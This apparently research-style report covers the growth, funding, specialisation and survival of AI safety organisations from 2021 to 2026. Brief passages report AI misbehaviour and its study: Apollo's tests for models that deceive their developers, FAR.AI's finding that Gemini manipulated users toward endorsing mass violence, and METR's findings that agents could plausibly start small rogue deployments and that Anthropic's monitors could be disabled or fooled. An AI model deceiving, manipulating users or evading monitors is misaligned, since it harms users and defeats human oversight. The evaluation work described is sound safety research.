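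If the number of new groups depended on available money, it should have dropped after FTX collapsed. The number of new technical groups in McAleese's tables did fall, from 14 in 2022 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 15 in 2024. But numbers this small vary a good deal by chance. If a coin toss had assigned each of the 24 technical groups from 2022 and 2023 to one year or the other, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would occur about 54% of the time. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the 2023 figure had fallen to about four or lower.

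The counts of separate new organisations and of non-technical entries both rose every year from 2022 to 2024. A large fall in funding might have slowed this growth, but it didn't stop it.

Philanthropic funding also grew more slowly than foundings between 2023 and 2024. By McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF together gave about $80 million in 2023 and $81 million in 2024. With the higher estimate for SFF, the 2024 total is about $95 million, an increase of less than a fifth, while the number of separate new organisations rose by more than half. Other sources made up some of the difference, including a $10 million programme at the US National Science Foundation, but that programme funds research at universities and existing non-profits.

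The Future Fund cannot have started the wave, because technical foundings had already tripled in 2021, before it existed. McAleese records that in 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave MIRI $15.6 million and the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency then worth $665 million, but both organisations were already years old. The LTFF is a better explanation for new groups because it funded half of the proposals in one round, though most of its grants were for individuals and too small to support a team.

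Money could still explain the wave if grants take time to produce organisations. A delay is plausible and would explain why foundings kept rising while funders were short of money. Hobbhahn launched Apollo the year after his LTFF grant, so someone who began on a grant in 2022 might well have founded a group in 2024. But nobody has measured the usual delay, and with only three yearly figures it is easy to find one that fits.

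McAleese himself concluded that money, talent and leadership all limited the field. He gave the example of the summer 2023 MATS programme, which accepted about 60 of 460 applicants and cost less than $1 million. There were enough applicants and, he thought, enough money to expand it. He guessed that too few people could mentor the participants or create such a programme. Donors could pay founders' salaries but could not quickly increase the number of people experienced enough to lead a group.

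### Investors' money

Some of the new groups didn't need donors. Conjecture, an AI safety company founded in London in 2022, had raised $25 million from venture capitalists by the time of McAleese's overview. That is not far below the $32 million he estimates the Future Fund gave to the whole field. Investors were already funding safety groups at the start of the period, and they could have made up for some of the fall in donations in 2023.

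Investor-backed companies could also account for much of the rise in new technical groups in 2024. If five of that year's new groups were investor-backed and none of the previous year's were, that would explain the entire increase from 10 to 15. Goodfire was one company in the 2024 group. The three AI security groups are also possible candidates, because businesses will pay to protect their systems. This remains only a possibility, because McAleese's tables don't show how each group was funded.

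Investors are much less likely to explain the growth in non-technical groups. Policy and advocacy groups have little to sell, yet their numbers grew faster than those of technical groups between 2022 and 2024. Investing and giving have also become harder to separate. Halcyon Futures, which helps people start AI safety organisations, offers non-profits grants of up to $3 million and invests up to $5 million, sometimes more, in companies.

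### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Donations have risen steeply since then. The table lists the largest entries in Manifund's bulletin as of 1 November 2026, with two small funders for comparison.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
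| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million |

The amounts for all the funders in the bulletin add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some of the money appears twice because funders give to each other, and the forecasts vary in quality. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million target, and by November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants.

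The increase from the $63.6 million that McAleese recorded for Open Philanthropy in 2024 to Manifund's $409 million for 2025 partly reflects different methods. Manifund's figure combines two Coefficient Giving funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's own figure for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 is $351 million. Even so, its giving must have multiplied within a year or two.

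Most of the money still comes from the same few people. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) said that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and the growing prominence of AI had not yet brought in many new donors. Moskovitz is the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. He also provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and is contributing to Lightcone Commons.

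Much of the new money goes to groups that already exist. Coefficient Giving's 232 grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. FAR.AI, a research group that received $460,000 from Open Philanthropy in July 2023, reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that several funders, including Coefficient Giving and SFF, had committed more than $30 million to it in 2025. McAleese's tables stop in September 2025, so they can't show whether that year's money also produced more new groups.

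The big funders grew, but the LTFF, which had made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, made only 20 in 2025. It closed in August 2026, having given just under $35 million in total. Its outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction, because some of them most valued grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics, which were also the hardest for the fund's parent charity to handle legally. Of the $3.7 million left, about $2.8 million was for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million went to start a successor.

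That successor is the Transformative AI Fund, the new fund for which EA Funds made its case about first grants. Its head, Lowe Lundin, works full-time, whereas the LTFF had relied on part-time managers whose main work was elsewhere in the field. It typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceeds $300,000. A group of five that spends $1 million a year would use up even $300,000 in less than four months, so the fund's grantees will still need a larger funder soon afterwards. By November none of its grants had appeared in EA Funds' public database.

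Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, tries to make it easier for several donors to fund the same applicants. It uses a version of SFF's method, in which evaluators rank the projects and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several donors want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. Habryka's team first expected to distribute $15–25 million in the opening round, but by November it expected about $45 million and had not yet published the results. Lightcone Commons charges 5% on top of each grant, and the team wants to hold a round every month, which would spare founders the long wait between SFF rounds.

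Larger funders have begun to look for founders as well. BlueDot Impact, which began by running AI safety courses, now offers new projects $20,000 to $200,000 for six to twelve months and takes about four weeks to decide. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which offers people starting AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It also published a list of initiatives it wants to fund, explaining that nobody has taken responsibility for solving some critical AI safety problems.

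## The view that new problems called for specialised groups

The third explanation for the wave resembles Coefficient Giving's belief that nobody had taken on some critical problems. On this view, language models became capable enough in the early 2020s to create tasks that no existing organisation was built to do. Someone had to test new models for dangerous abilities before companies released them. People outside the companies needed tools to examine systems that even their makers did not fully understand. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians and journalists who had never thought about AI risk wanted advice on it. Universities move slowly and reward publications, think tanks employed few engineers, and the companies could not credibly certify their own products.

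If the tasks were distinct, that would explain why the new groups were narrow as well as numerous. The other two views are weaker on this point, because a surplus of researchers and a supply of willing donors could just as easily have produced a few large institutes as dozens of small ones.

### Model evaluation

Apollo Research's founders built their group around one danger, strategic deception, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. They launched six months after ChatGPT came out, but their announcement does not mention it. They expected sufficiently capable models to fool any purely behavioural test, so evaluators would eventually have to look inside the models. In 2023 no interpretability method was good enough to use on the best models, so the group planned to work on interpretability and behavioural tests in parallel and combine them later.

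Apollo proposed behavioural tests that would check separately for the abilities a model needs to deceive, such as having goals, planning towards them and understanding its own situation. The tests would mostly avoid the most dangerous question, whether a model can carry out a whole deception. Apollo's founders compared this to finding out that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but can't build one. They did not claim that such tests would make AI safe, but if evaluators could catch a deceptive model before release, researchers would get many attempts at fixing it instead of one.

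A similar project already existed at the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit. This was METR, then called ARC Evals. On its home page from that period, METR described experimental work by a small team that had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative. In one of its examples, an anonymous user had given ChatGPT, one of the new chatbots, internet access and the ability to run code, then told it to destroy humanity.

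ARC Evals tested models for many abilities, including copying themselves and acquiring resources, while Apollo wanted to study deception in more depth. Apollo's founders also argued that a second team would be worth having even if it did the same work, because the two would make somewhat different mistakes. If each team misses a dangerous model one time in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in 25, but a second team with the same blind spots adds nothing. Evaluators who know each other, use similar methods and depend on the same few companies for access may well share some blind spots. The argument also sets no limit on the number of teams, though each new one would add less than the last.

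Independence is a stronger reason to keep evaluators outside the companies. An employee who reports that a model is too dangerous to sell is asking the employer to give up revenue. Apollo's founders saw that an outside auditor could come under similar pressure. They considered selling audits, but thought that trying to maximise profit from them would create perverse incentives. They would have preferred to rely on donations or public money. However, an independent evaluator could still be large and study every danger at once.

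### Interpretability

Transluce launched in October 2024 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders argued in their opening letter that companies cannot be the main judges of their own systems' safety because they have commercial interests in the result. They wanted the public to be able to check the tools used to inspect AI. They also thought existing methods needed too much manual work, so they planned to train AI agents to examine other models and explain them to humans.

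One reader used such a tool after Llama, Meta's language model, told him there were zero Rs in "berry". The tool showed him which of the model's artificial neurons were most active, and some of them seemed to concern currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is short for rupees. When he suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the right answer. This is a single anecdote about a trivial mistake, but it shows the kind of work the founders hoped to automate.

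Transluce planned to start with open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and to work with companies and governments once others had checked its methods. Another reader asked how this would work for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights are secret. Outsiders can study how such models behave, but they need the company's permission to look inside. A third comment was that openness itself has a drawback, because companies can train their models to do well on any test they can run themselves, whereas an evaluator who offers testing as a service knows how many times a company has tried.

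Goodfire, which entered the field in the same year, began with a product. In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) described tools to help developers find and fix faults in AI systems. Lightspeed Venture Partners was the lead investor. One of its partners expected developers to use Goodfire's tools as a basic component when building with language models, according to VentureBeat's *Goodfire raises $7M for its brain surgery-like AI observability platform*. Venture capital firms need something customers will pay for, which favours a company with one clear product over an institute that studies AI risk in general.

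Goodfire's founders later gave a broader motive in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, writing that they had started the company because every leading model was a black box that made important decisions unpredictably. By then they were announcing a $150 million investment that valued the company at $1.25 billion, as SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* reported on 5 February 2026. Transluce and Goodfire therefore started from much the same technical problem. That problem alone does not explain why Transluce became a charity that publishes its tools and Goodfire a company that sells them.

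### Policy advocacy

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) launched in August 2023 with an opinion poll. YouGov had surveyed 1,001 American voters that July, and 72% preferred to slow down AI development while 8% wanted to speed it up. According to AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, most people working on AI policy were academics or had a stake in advancing the technology. It claimed that nobody was both measuring and shaping public opinion while also recommending laws. AIPI's founder, Daniel Colson, planned to use regular polls to show politicians that voters would support them if they regulated AI.

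The gap was narrower than AIPI claimed. The Future of Life Institute was already advocating AI policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain. AIPI's new contribution was to build an advocacy group around polling, but an organisation that wants to shape opinion has a reason to ask questions that produce the answers it wants. AIPI was also careless with the main numbers in its release, which gives the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% at the top and 86% further down. It did admit in the release that voters cared less about AI than about other political issues.

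ControlAI's founding is even easier to connect to an event, the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the group formed in October 2023, shortly before the summit. AI companies were promoting "responsible scaling policies", under which they would keep building more powerful models while adding safeguards. ControlAI believed that these policies would in practice allow development without limits, and it campaigned to keep governments from endorsing them. The summit's final statement did not endorse them. ControlAI takes credit for this, but offers no evidence of what the statement would have contained without the campaign.

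The summit was over within weeks, and by December ControlAI was campaigning against deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings). In March 2025 it began a campaign against superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The summit explains why the group formed when it did, but not why it continued. The group specialised in campaigning and changed subjects as opportunities arose.

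American law is another reason for advocates to work separately. An ordinary US charity, a 501(c)(3), can do only a limited amount of lobbying. Under a fixed scale that these charities can opt into, a charity that spends $1 million a year may spend at most $175,000 on lobbying. Another kind of non-profit, a 501(c)(4), can lobby without a spending limit, but gifts to it are generally not tax-deductible. ControlAI's *About Us* lists a 501(c)(4) in the United States and a non-profit company in Britain. A research charity that wanted to lobby heavily would need a separate 501(c)(4). A group that tests AI companies' models might also prefer to leave campaigning to others, because it could lose access to the models if it attacked the companies in public.

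### Shared offices and national centres

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened its office in September 2023. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues wrote in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* that London had many researchers and engineers who wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to San Francisco. No other office in the city was dedicated to them. Researchers working alone were less productive, struggled to find co-founders and lost time setting up legal entities to receive grants. LISA offered them desks, meals, visa help and colleagues to question their ideas, and planned to provide fiscal sponsorship.

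These reasons overlap with the first explanation for the wave. Fox and colleagues wrote that many strong people finished training programmes without finding jobs, and LISA meant to support them until they did. LISA's service also depended on other groups. Apollo, Leap Laboratories and BlueDot Impact all worked from its office, and the heads of some of these groups sat on its advisory board. Several small organisations in one city need services that a large institute would provide for itself. LISA is therefore stronger evidence for new problems created by the wave itself than for new problems created by advances in AI.

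The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), founded in Paris in March 2024, is a counterexample to the claim that new groups were specialised. Its eight employees and three freelancers taught university courses, advised officials, did technical research and helped YouTubers make videos about AI risk. In one research project, CeSIA tested filters meant to block attempts to trick a language model into misbehaving, and every filter did badly on at least one set of tests.

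CeSIA's founders defended this breadth by arguing that each kind of work helped the others. Research gave them credible examples to show officials, and teaching helped them find capable people. They had also noticed that France was about to host an international AI summit and was building its own system for testing models. CeSIA's purpose was tied to one place, and a broad programme can suit that kind of purpose. The founders said they might narrow their focus later, and they were already turning ML4Good, a ten-day training course they had created, into a separate organisation.

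### Why groups stayed narrow

Many founders already had a project in mind. The founders of Timaeus started it to pursue one branch of mathematics, and Apollo Research's first eight members agreed on a fairly concrete agenda before they launched. If they had joined a larger institute, they would have had to persuade its managers to support that agenda and might have had to drop it when priorities changed. To attract staff, Apollo later told applicants that it chose its own research agenda and decided what to publish.

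Funders may also find a single claim easier to judge than a broad programme. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* uses one sentence to describe what the new group would study. Its *London Initiative for Safe AI — London Coworking Space* records £640,000 over two years for a single service. A grantmaker can fairly easily check whether researchers are using an office, but would find it much harder to tell whether a group working on research, education and policy has improved a country's attitude to AI risk.

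CeSIA had a broad programme and still raised money from five named funders and several smaller ones. But some of its grants were for particular projects. Ryan Kidd directed most of the money for its textbook through Manifund, and a European Union programme paid for some of its training courses. Even a broad organisation may have to divide its work into separate projects when it asks for money.

### Demand from governments

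The British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, which became the AI Safety Institute by the end of that year. The US government announced its own institute in November 2023 and appointed its leadership the following February. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the British institute's initial investment at £100 million and the American institute's 2024–25 budget at $10 million. Both institutes planned to test models before and after release, and they needed people who already knew how to do that.

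Few people had the relevant expertise, and some of them worked in or near the new groups. The US AI Safety Institute hired Paul Christiano, who had advised the project that became METR, as its head of AI safety. The British institute recruited researchers from LISA's office and worked with Apollo as a partner. Demand also spread well beyond specialists. In February 2024 the US government created a consortium to support its institute, with more than 200 members, including Queen Mary University of London, though membership did not necessarily bring them work.

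A well-funded government institute could also have made small groups unnecessary. Fox and colleagues considered this possibility for LISA and rejected it, because the British institute concentrated on testing the most advanced models while researchers at LISA could do more basic work. That answer is less convincing for an evaluation group, because the institute also did evaluations and might hire the group's staff.

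In France, the new group CeSIA was advising officials on a national testing body in 2024, before that body existed. The national measurement laboratory announced the body's opening the following February (LNE, 2025). There, at least, people from the new groups helped shape the government's demand for model testing.

### Do the dates fit?

The totals below use the founding dates in McAleese's tables to compare 2021 and 2022, almost all of which came before ChatGPT's release, with 2023 and 2024, which came after it.

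| | 2021–2022 | 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical entries | 23 | 25 |
| Non-technical entries | 6 | 18 |
| Separate new organisations | 19 | 36 |

The number of technical entries barely changed, while non-technical entries tripled. If each of the 24 non-technical entries had been equally likely to fall in either period, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The view therefore fits policy and advocacy groups best, and the dates of AIPI and ControlAI are consistent with it. But several things happened together in 2023, so the totals cannot be used to determine how much of the rise came from ChatGPT, public warnings by well-known scientists or governments' own plans.

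New problems changed what technical groups worked on more than how many there were. Interpretability and AI security made up a larger share of entrants in 2024 than in 2022, though the numbers are small. Separate organisations also increased more than non-technical entries did, which suggests that independent technical groups became somewhat more common even though the total number of technical groups hardly changed.

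Government institutes were set up too late to have prompted the first evaluation groups. METR's project was running before the British taskforce existed, and Apollo launched about five weeks after the taskforce was announced, with a team and starter funding in place. LISA's founders mention the Bletchley summit and the British institute as advantages of London, but their office opened before either. The founders may still have acted on the government's plans, which were public by the summer.

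The timing is harder to explain for interpretability groups. Researchers had been trying to understand neural networks for years before ChatGPT, so Transluce and Goodfire did not both appear in 2024 because the problem was new. Better open-weight models may have helped, since they gave outsiders something worth studying without a company's permission. Transluce used Meta's Llama 3.1 in its first tools and launched about three months after the model's release, though its founders must have begun work before the release.

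### Reasons written to persuade

Most of the evidence for this view comes from founders explaining why their organisations were necessary, often while asking for money. On 29 May 2023, Apollo Research estimated on its website that it could use a further $4–6 million. By 4 June it had increased its estimate to $7–10 million after revising its hiring plans. In its Manifund appeal, *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, Transluce presents its work as a way of giving the public more control over AI and boasts of recruits from leading companies. Goodfire's press release quoted a former OpenAI researcher who saw a "critical gap" between research and practical use, and thought Goodfire's team the best one to fill it.

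Founders' stated reasons are most likely to be misleading because of what they omit. Few people would tell a donor that they started an organisation because nobody hired them or because they wanted to be in charge. Apollo's announcement does not mention Hobbhahn's unsuccessful job search. Both explanations can be true, since the need for tests of deception could explain why he chose that subject, and the lack of a job could explain why he was free to start an organisation.

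Some groups wrote their announcements for audiences that wanted something other than a good use of their money. AIPI wrote for journalists and politicians, who needed a simple story about public opinion, and Goodfire wrote for customers and investors. A group's later work is better evidence than its announcement. Apollo became a partner of the British institute, as it had hoped, so its claim that governments would need evaluators was more than a sales pitch. But this does not prove that the work required a new organisation, since ARC Evals might have done it if given more money and staff.

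### Demand for evaluators in 2026

By 2026 companies had begun to pay for the services that evaluators had offered three years earlier. In January, Apollo Research (2026) reported fast-growing demand for its research and tests, and it set up a team to build products, beginning with software that monitors AI agents. In September, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators should get better access than outsiders usually do, but they may find it harder to stay independent of the people they work beside.

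Laws are adding to the demand. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. In Europe, CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* describes the European Commission's power to have general-purpose models evaluated and to fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Unlike the voluntary commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI, a legal requirement gives auditors work even when a company would rather not hire them. Much of that work could go to large auditing firms, since a small group may not have enough staff to examine several companies every year.

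This demand cannot have caused any groups to be founded in 2022 or 2023, though their founders may have expected it. Some also worked to create it. Apollo planned from the start to help governments draft rules on auditing. In July 2026, CeSIA and six other European organisations wrote to the president of the European Commission, urging the EU to enforce its AI law.

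## How many of the groups lasted

Apollo Research and METR began testing models when few people would pay for it, and both survived long enough to benefit when demand grew. Most of the other listed groups from 2022 to 2024 seem to have lasted too. But the lists record existing groups much more reliably than defunct ones, so the true survival rate is lower than they suggest, by an unknown amount.

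### What counts as lasting

A group is operating if there is dated evidence of its work in 2026, such as a publication, a recruitment round or a grant for a new project. It has grown if it is operating and clearly has more staff than at an earlier date. It is dormant if it has shown no activity for a year but has not announced that it is closing. It has been absorbed if its work continues inside another organisation, and converted if its work continues under a new legal form. It has closed if its founders have said so or a reliable record shows it.

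Dormancy is the hardest of these to establish. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes two advocacy websites that looked much alike at first. The compiler thought one, Legal Safety Lab, was abandoned, perhaps wrongly. The other, the Alliance for Secure AI Action, offered a smarter version of the same call to action, but it also had recent articles, nine staff and a "six-figure advertising campaign" in 2025.

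A public directory of the field, last updated on 25 March 2026, lists both of them without comment. An entry is weak evidence that a group is active, because the directory still includes the NYU Alignment Research Group, which McAleese records as closed in 2024, and Ought, a non-profit that moved most of its staff to a new company in 2023. In the table below, "listed" means that a group had an entry in March 2026 but no dated evidence of its work in 2026 has been found.

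| Group | Founded | FTEs in 2025 (McAleese) | Other staff counts | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | 2022 | 15 | 12 (late 2023), at least 22 (staff page) | Grown |
| Apart Research | 2022 | 30 | — | Operating |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | 25 | — | Operating |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | 10 | — | Listed |
| Conjecture | 2022 | 10 | — | Listed |
| PIBBSS | 2022 | 5 | — | Listed |
| Aligned AI | 2022 | 2 | — | Listed |
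| NYU Alignment Research Group | 2022 | 5 | — | Closed, 2024 |
| METR | 2022 or 2023 | 31 | at least 32 (November 2026) | Grown |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | 19 | 8 (May 2023), 36 (July 2026) | Grown, and converted to a company |
| SaferAI | 2023 | 14 | — | Listed |
| London Initiative for Safe AI | 2023 | 10 | — | Listed |
| ControlAI | 2023 | 10 | — | Listed |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 | — | Absorbed (merged with Resolution) |
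| Cadenza Labs | 2023 | 3 | — | Listed |
| Orthogonal | 2023 | 1 | — | Listed |
| AI Policy Institute | 2023 | 1 | — | Listed |
| Center for AI Policy | 2023 | not in tables | — | Closed |
| Arkose | uncertain | not in tables | — | Closed |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 | — | Operating |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 | — | Operating status listed only |
| Palisade Research | 2024 | 6 | — | Listed |
| CeSIA | 2024 | 5 | 8 employees, 3 freelancers (2024) | Operating |
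| Simplex | 2024 | 2 | — | Listed |

Seven of the 24 groups were operating in 2026, counting those that had grown. Timaeus had merged into a larger group, and three had closed. For the other thirteen, the only evidence is a directory listing. Some of those, such as ControlAI and Transluce, are probably active. McAleese's table lists Orthogonal as one person, who could stop work without anybody updating a directory. No group in the table can be shown to be dormant, mostly because dormancy is hard to prove.

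The staff columns measure different things. McAleese estimated full-time equivalents working on AI safety, while a staff page lists everyone. The drop from eleven people to five at CeSIA doesn't establish that it lost staff, because the first number is its own count of employees and freelancers and the second is an outsider's estimate.

METR belongs to the wave whether its founding is dated to 2022 or 2023. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* uses 2022, when Beth Barnes started ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center. McAleese uses 2023, when the project took its present name.

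### The survival rate, step by step

The tables in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* contain 39 technical and 22 non-technical entries with founding dates from 2022 to 2024. Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and the British AI Security Institute each appear in both tables, and MIRI is an old institute that McAleese entered again when it turned to advocacy. Removing the three duplicates and MIRI leaves 57 groups. McAleese marks one, the NYU group, as closed, so by his record 56 of the 57 (98%) had survived to September 2025.

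The tables omit two groups known to have closed: the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, and Arkose, which helped machine-learning researchers move into AI safety. Adding both lowers the survival rate to 56 of 59, or 95%. Arkose's founding year is uncertain. If it began before 2022, it doesn't belong in the calculation, and the rate is 56 of 58, or 97%.

The tables may also omit other groups, including some that survived. If they omit C further closures and S further survivors, the survival rate is (56 + S) ÷ (59 + S + C). Nobody has counted either, so the last three rows below are only illustrations.

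| Assumption | Survivors | Groups founded | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables as they stand | 56 | 57 | 98% |
| Two known closures added | 56 | 59 | 95% |
| Four more closures | 56 | 63 | 89% |
| Twenty more closures | 56 | 79 | 71% |
| Twenty more closures and twenty more survivors | 76 | 99 | 77% |

Four unrecorded closures would be enough to bring the survival rate below 90%. Bringing it down to half would take 53, nearly as many as the number of groups in the tables. A survival rate between 70% and 95% is therefore plausible, but it is hard to believe that most of the groups closed, at least if only groups with staff are counted.

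The 57 entries also include government bodies and professors' research groups, which do not depend on donors in the same way. The NYU group was itself a professor's team. McAleese's tables record no closures among the 47 separate new organisations. Adding the two known closures gives a survival rate of 47 out of 49, or 96%. If there were twenty more closures, the rate would be 47 out of 69, or 68%.

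These figures stop in September 2025. Six months later, 39 of the 47 organisations (83%) had their own entries in the public directory. The Harvard student team did not, though the directory mentions it in the entry for a group that supports it. The other seven without entries were the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, the Cosmos Institute, Decode Research, Guide Labs, Realm Labs, Tilde and Virtue AI. The directory covers only what its editors consider key organisations, so a missing entry does not mean a group has closed. Five of those seven work on interpretability or AI security, and the editors may know fewer of the companies in those areas.

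### Why the lists favour survivors

The technical table goes back to MIRI's founding in 2000, but all three closures it lists happened in 2024: the NYU group, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI's technical research. The table probably omits some earlier closures, since it seems unlikely that no technical group closed in the previous 24 years.

The non-technical table has no column for closures, so McAleese could mark closures among the 39 technical entries from the wave but not among the 18 that appear only in the non-technical table. The survival rate for the technical entries is 38 of 39, or 97%. For the other 18, the table shows only that he found the groups in 2025 and thought they belonged in it. He was trying to measure the size of the field, and groups that had already closed would not have added to his headcount.

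He searched the web in 2025, which made such groups hard to find in any case. A group that started in 2022 and closed a year later would have turned up only if some trace of it was still online two years after that. Three people who spent a small grant on a failed project may leave only an expired web address, while a well-known institute leaves papers, articles about its closure and former staff who mention it. Judging survival from a list that is missing such failures is called survivorship bias.

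A list made earlier would help, because it would include groups that later disappeared. Issa Rice built one, a website called AI Watch that tracks people and organisations in the field. It was last updated in June 2024 and groups positions under 155 organisations. But 6,172 of its 9,061 positions (68%) have no end date, either because the person was still in the job or because nobody had entered a date. Without knowing which, it is impossible to tell when the last person left an organisation.

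AI Watch is also weak on new groups. It records 931 positions starting in 2021 but only 534 in 2023, while McAleese's count of organisations was rising. Data entry probably fell behind. Rice says the site's current funder pays mostly for updates to organisations already on it, plus some new effective altruist ones. A small group that started in 2022 could have closed without appearing on AI Watch or McAleese's list.

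McAleese's tables leave out at least three groups: Leap Laboratories, Eleos AI and Encultured AI, a start-up associated with the researcher Andrew Critch. AI Watch does include Encultured AI. Eleos went on to attract substantial funding, so the omitted groups did not all fail. The calculation with twenty vanished groups adds only closures to McAleese's total, which makes survival look somewhat worse than it probably was.

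The many abandoned websites that the MATS contractor found are the best evidence that failures are missing from the count. The contractor jokingly put their number at "a million" and gave no real estimate. Most of these sites seem to have been one person's weekend project. The survival rate is very low if every such site counts as a new organisation, but it barely changes if only groups with paid staff count, because that excludes most of the sites. Much of the uncertainty about survival is therefore uncertainty about what counts as founding an organisation.

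### Comparison with other new organisations

The best-known benchmark is the survival rate of new businesses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks new workplaces with employees, and as a long-run average, roughly 80% survive one year, 70% two years and 60% three. These rates can be compared with those for the groups founded in 2024, 2023 and 2022, which were about one, two and three years old in September 2025.

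If the new groups survived only at those rates, no better than ordinary businesses, the tables must be missing about 17 closures. The tables have 22 separate survivors founded in 2024, which at 80% survival implies about 27 or 28 foundings. The 14 survivors from 2023 imply 20 foundings, and the 11 from 2022 imply about 18. That makes roughly 66 foundings and 19 closures, two of which are already known.

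Seventeen is possible in a field with so many small projects, but all of them would have to be organisations that employed somebody, because the business figures leave out websites without staff. The AI safety groups therefore probably survived more often than new American businesses do, though the evidence cannot establish this.

Even a real advantage would be hard to interpret. A new restaurant that can't attract customers may lose money from its first week, but a research charity with a two-year grant can operate for two years whether or not its research is any good. Open Philanthropy's grant to the London Initiative for Safe AI, for example, covered two years. A group founded in 2024 on such a grant would have been unlikely to close by September 2025.

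Other charities would be a closer comparison, but charity registers show how long a registration lasts, not how long people keep working. In the United States, a charity that stops filing annual returns loses its tax exemption only after missing three in a row, so a group that registered in 2022 and stopped work soon after could have appeared active until 2025. Many of the new AI safety groups would not appear in a register under their own names because they began under fiscal sponsorship. No published survival rate for charities is comparable enough to show whether these groups did better or worse.

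### Surviving and succeeding

Survival would be a poor measure of success even with perfect records, because a very small group can continue on little money whether or not its work is useful. McAleese lists Orthogonal, the AI Policy Institute, Luthien and AI Lab Watch at one full-time equivalent (FTE) each. A group that size can last as long as one person has savings, a modest grant or another job.

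Counting only groups that are still separate organisations can also make a success look like a failure. In January 2026 Timaeus was still recruiting researchers and engineers as contractors at $50 to $100 an hour. It then merged with Resolution, which is far better funded. Counting Timaeus as a loss lowers the survival rate from 95% to 93%, even though its founders' research probably has more money than before.

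Looking at what the surviving groups did is more useful than counting them. FAR.AI tested whether AI models would try to persuade people of dangerous ideas. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence while refusing a direct request to do the same. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge was explaining why it had given FAR.AI $500,000, so it had reason to choose a flattering example, but a change in a widely used product is still much better evidence of success than a working website.

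METR is another example. In 2023 it had not completed an evaluation it considered authoritative. By the spring of 2026 it had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. Very few organisations of any age could have arranged that access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software and was able to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort.

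A very high survival rate might be a bad sign. When EA Funds launched its new fund in 2026, it expected most first grants to achieve little. If donors took similar risks in 2022 to 2024 and almost no groups closed, some groups probably carried on after their ideas had failed. Donors might instead have backed only low-risk projects, but that is less likely because they made small first grants to people without a track record.

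### Which groups grew

Most of the survivors stayed small. In McAleese's tables, the 47 separate new organisations have 382 FTEs between them, and the median organisation has five. The eight largest are METR, Apart Research, Goodfire, Epoch AI, PauseAI, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Transluce. Together they have 184 FTEs, 48% of the total.

Age explains some of the difference in size. Groups founded in 2022 average about eleven FTEs and those from 2023 about ten, but those from 2024 average only five or six. Goodfire and Transluce, however, were both founded in 2024 and had already reached 29 and 15 FTEs.

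Apollo Research has the clearest record of growth. It launched with eight people in May 2023, and in July 2026 its website listed 36 staff, 27 of them in technical jobs. In between, it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and, by its own account, ran evaluations for all the major AI companies. It has opened an office in San Francisco, and its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) advertised jobs there and in London for the team that monitors AI agents.

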